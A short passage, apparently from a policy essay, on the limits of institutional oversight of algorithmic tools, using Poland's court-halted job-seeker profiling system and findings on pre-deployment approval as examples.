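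Institutional oversight also has a mixed record. Poland's auditors and Constitutional Court stopped the profiling tool, which individual counsellors could not do, but only after it had sorted job seekers for years. The court objected to how the government had made the rules, not to the accuracy of the profiles. Requiring approval before deployment could prevent such delays if the approving body is willing to refuse. Pandey and Saxena's findings on public consultation suggest that refusals are uncommon.
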